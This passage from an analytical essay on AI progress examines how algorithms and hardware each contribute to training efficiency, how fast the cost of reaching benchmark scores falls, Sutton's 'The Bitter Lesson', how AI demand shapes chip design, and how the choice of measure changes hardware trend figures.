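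The weak point of this analysis is its extrapolation from networks of at most 29 million weights to training runs of about 10²² FLOP. A slight change in the LSTM's exponent changes the total a lot, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930-fold from another version of the work, about twice the figure above. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. The contribution that doesn't depend on scale is 2.6-fold over 11 years in both versions, or about 9% a year.

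*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to computation, with growth in training computation contributing a factor of nearly 5,000 and methods that spread through the industry contributing a factor of 7.5. Methods that developers keep to themselves matter too, since the computation needed for a given capability differs by up to 61-fold between developers.

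If most algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in computation would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Hardware's 22% share would then understate its importance, because some of the progress credited to algorithms depended on more computation. The transformer's other advantage over the LSTM is that parallel training gets more FLOP out of a chip each second, which counting FLOP doesn't capture.

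### The falling price of a benchmark score

The cost of running a trained model has fallen much faster than the cost of the hardware. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of performance fell faster in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, than in games, where it fell 7- to 10-fold.

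Hardware explains only a small part of the 13-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given score. Its price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for about 16% of the fall in logarithmic terms and leaves a factor of almost nine. Smaller models, better software and competition between sellers can all contribute to the rest. The cost fell 75-fold a year just after a score was first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra when nobody else can match a model, and that this premium disappears as rivals catch up.

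In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that the algorithmic figure is based on two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period.

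The choice of price matters even more than the choice of benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models.

| Measure | Change per year, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Price per token of the same model | Fell about 10% |
| Price per token at the same quality | Fell about 52%, or roughly twofold |
| Price per completed task | Stopped falling |

The price per task held up because reasoning models write many more tokens for each task. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure is much larger partly because they track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks posted prices across the market. Benchmarks are another source of error. When Zhu removed those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the quality-adjusted rate, originally estimated as a fall of 0.73 log points a year, changed by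 0.49.

A 13-fold fall in price shows how quickly performance that models have already reached becomes cheaper. It does not mean the best models are 13 times as good. Lower prices matter a lot to someone who wants to run thousands of agents, but less to someone whose problem no existing model can solve.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but more general methods, namely search and learning, later overtake it by using far more computation. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

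Sutton's argument assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper. He noted that if the amount available never changed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

Since 2004, parallel computation has become cheaper faster than serial computation. If the amount of parallel arithmetic a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, it grows 29-fold in ten years. Over the same period, a single core that improves by 5% to 21% a year becomes only 1.6 to 6.7 times as fast. A general method that needs long chains of dependent steps therefore benefits little from the cheaper parallel arithmetic. Critics can object that the methods Sutton counts as winners since 2004 may have won because they suited the available chips, an effect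 Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

The older examples mostly hold up despite this objection. Statistical methods took over speech recognition well before GPUs could run neural networks, and Deep Blue won its match in 1997. Serial and parallel computation were both getting cheaper then, and methods that relied on hand-written knowledge still fell behind. Sutton's argument concerns methods that improve with more computation, whether neural or symbolic. Deep Blue was a symbolic program, and the tree search it used is one of these methods.

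Sutton's defenders can also reply that researchers adapt general methods to whatever hardware is cheap, as they did with the transformer and the newer recurrent networks that train in parallel. But that means chips help determine which general method succeeds. The bitter lesson is good advice against relying on hand-written rules, but it is much less useful for choosing between two learning methods when only one runs well on a GPU.

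The assumption about cheap computation in "The Bitter Lesson" also describes the present less well than the past. By Epoch AI's rates, falling costs explain only about a fifth of the growth in training computation, and higher spending explains most of the rest. If budgets level off, frontier researchers will move closer to the case Sutton set aside, in which computation grows slowly and better ideas are worth more. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable ideas would still be those whose benefits grow with scale.

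### How AI demand shapes chips

In 2012, hardware was almost an external cause of AI progress, because the video game market had funded the GPUs that trained AlexNet. This changed from about 2015, as Google and then Nvidia designed chips around neural networks. According to Dally, features suited to these networks have raised peak speed far more than better manufacturing has.

AI companies' spending encourages this work. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted sales of AI chips grew from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The money that success in AI brings in pays for chips that suit current methods, and those chips make the same methods cheaper to run.

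This makes a simple comparison of the two trends misleading. If AI performance and price-performance rise together, better chips may have improved the AI, or demand for AI may have led to better chips. For the same reason, the factors in the training formula depend on each other. A sharp fall in AI spending would probably slow chip development as well, so the earlier forecast for flat budgets may be too optimistic.

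High demand can also slow improvements in price-performance for a while. Quarterly spending on H100s and the closely related H200 rose from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion during 2023, and Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 that year and $28,000 the next.

Government policy affects the figures too. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on the speed of chips sold to China, and it offers about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. Buyers still spent about $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the original H100, so it is better at generating text than one would expect from its peak speed.

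A researcher could get closer to a cause outside AI by leaving out the gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. Chip speed then grows about 20% a year, which would explain about 12% of 4.5-fold annual growth in training computation, compared with 31% for all the growth in speed per chip. Even this slower growth partly depends on AI, because sales of AI chips now help pay for new factories and manufacturing processes.

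### Questions to ask about a hardware trend

Dally's 5,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2024 is a good test case, because a few questions change it a great deal.

| Question | Answer for the 5,000-fold gain | What another measure gives |
|---|---|---|
| Which operation? | Matrix multiplication | About 40-fold for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, at Rahman's 36% a year |
| Which number format? | From 32 bits to 4 bits, with zeros skipped | About 600-fold at 16 bits |
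| Per chip, per watt or per dollar? | Per chip | About 140-fold per watt at 16 bits, or 28-fold per dollar at Epoch AI's long-run rate |
| Peak or achieved? | Peak | About 32-fold for a program limited by memory bandwidth |

These figures are all correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A company with a fixed power supply should look at speed per watt, and one with a fixed budget at speed per dollar. Someone running a model that generates text for a single user should start with memory bandwidth.

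How much faster a program runs also depends on how much of its work can run in parallel. Suppose a program in 2012 spent 99% of its time on matrix multiplication and 1% on serial steps. By 2024 the multiplication runs 600 times as fast, while the serial steps, improving by 5% a year, run 1.8 times as fast. The whole program is then about 140 times as fast. If serial steps had taken 10% of the time in 2012, the program would be only about 17 times as fast.
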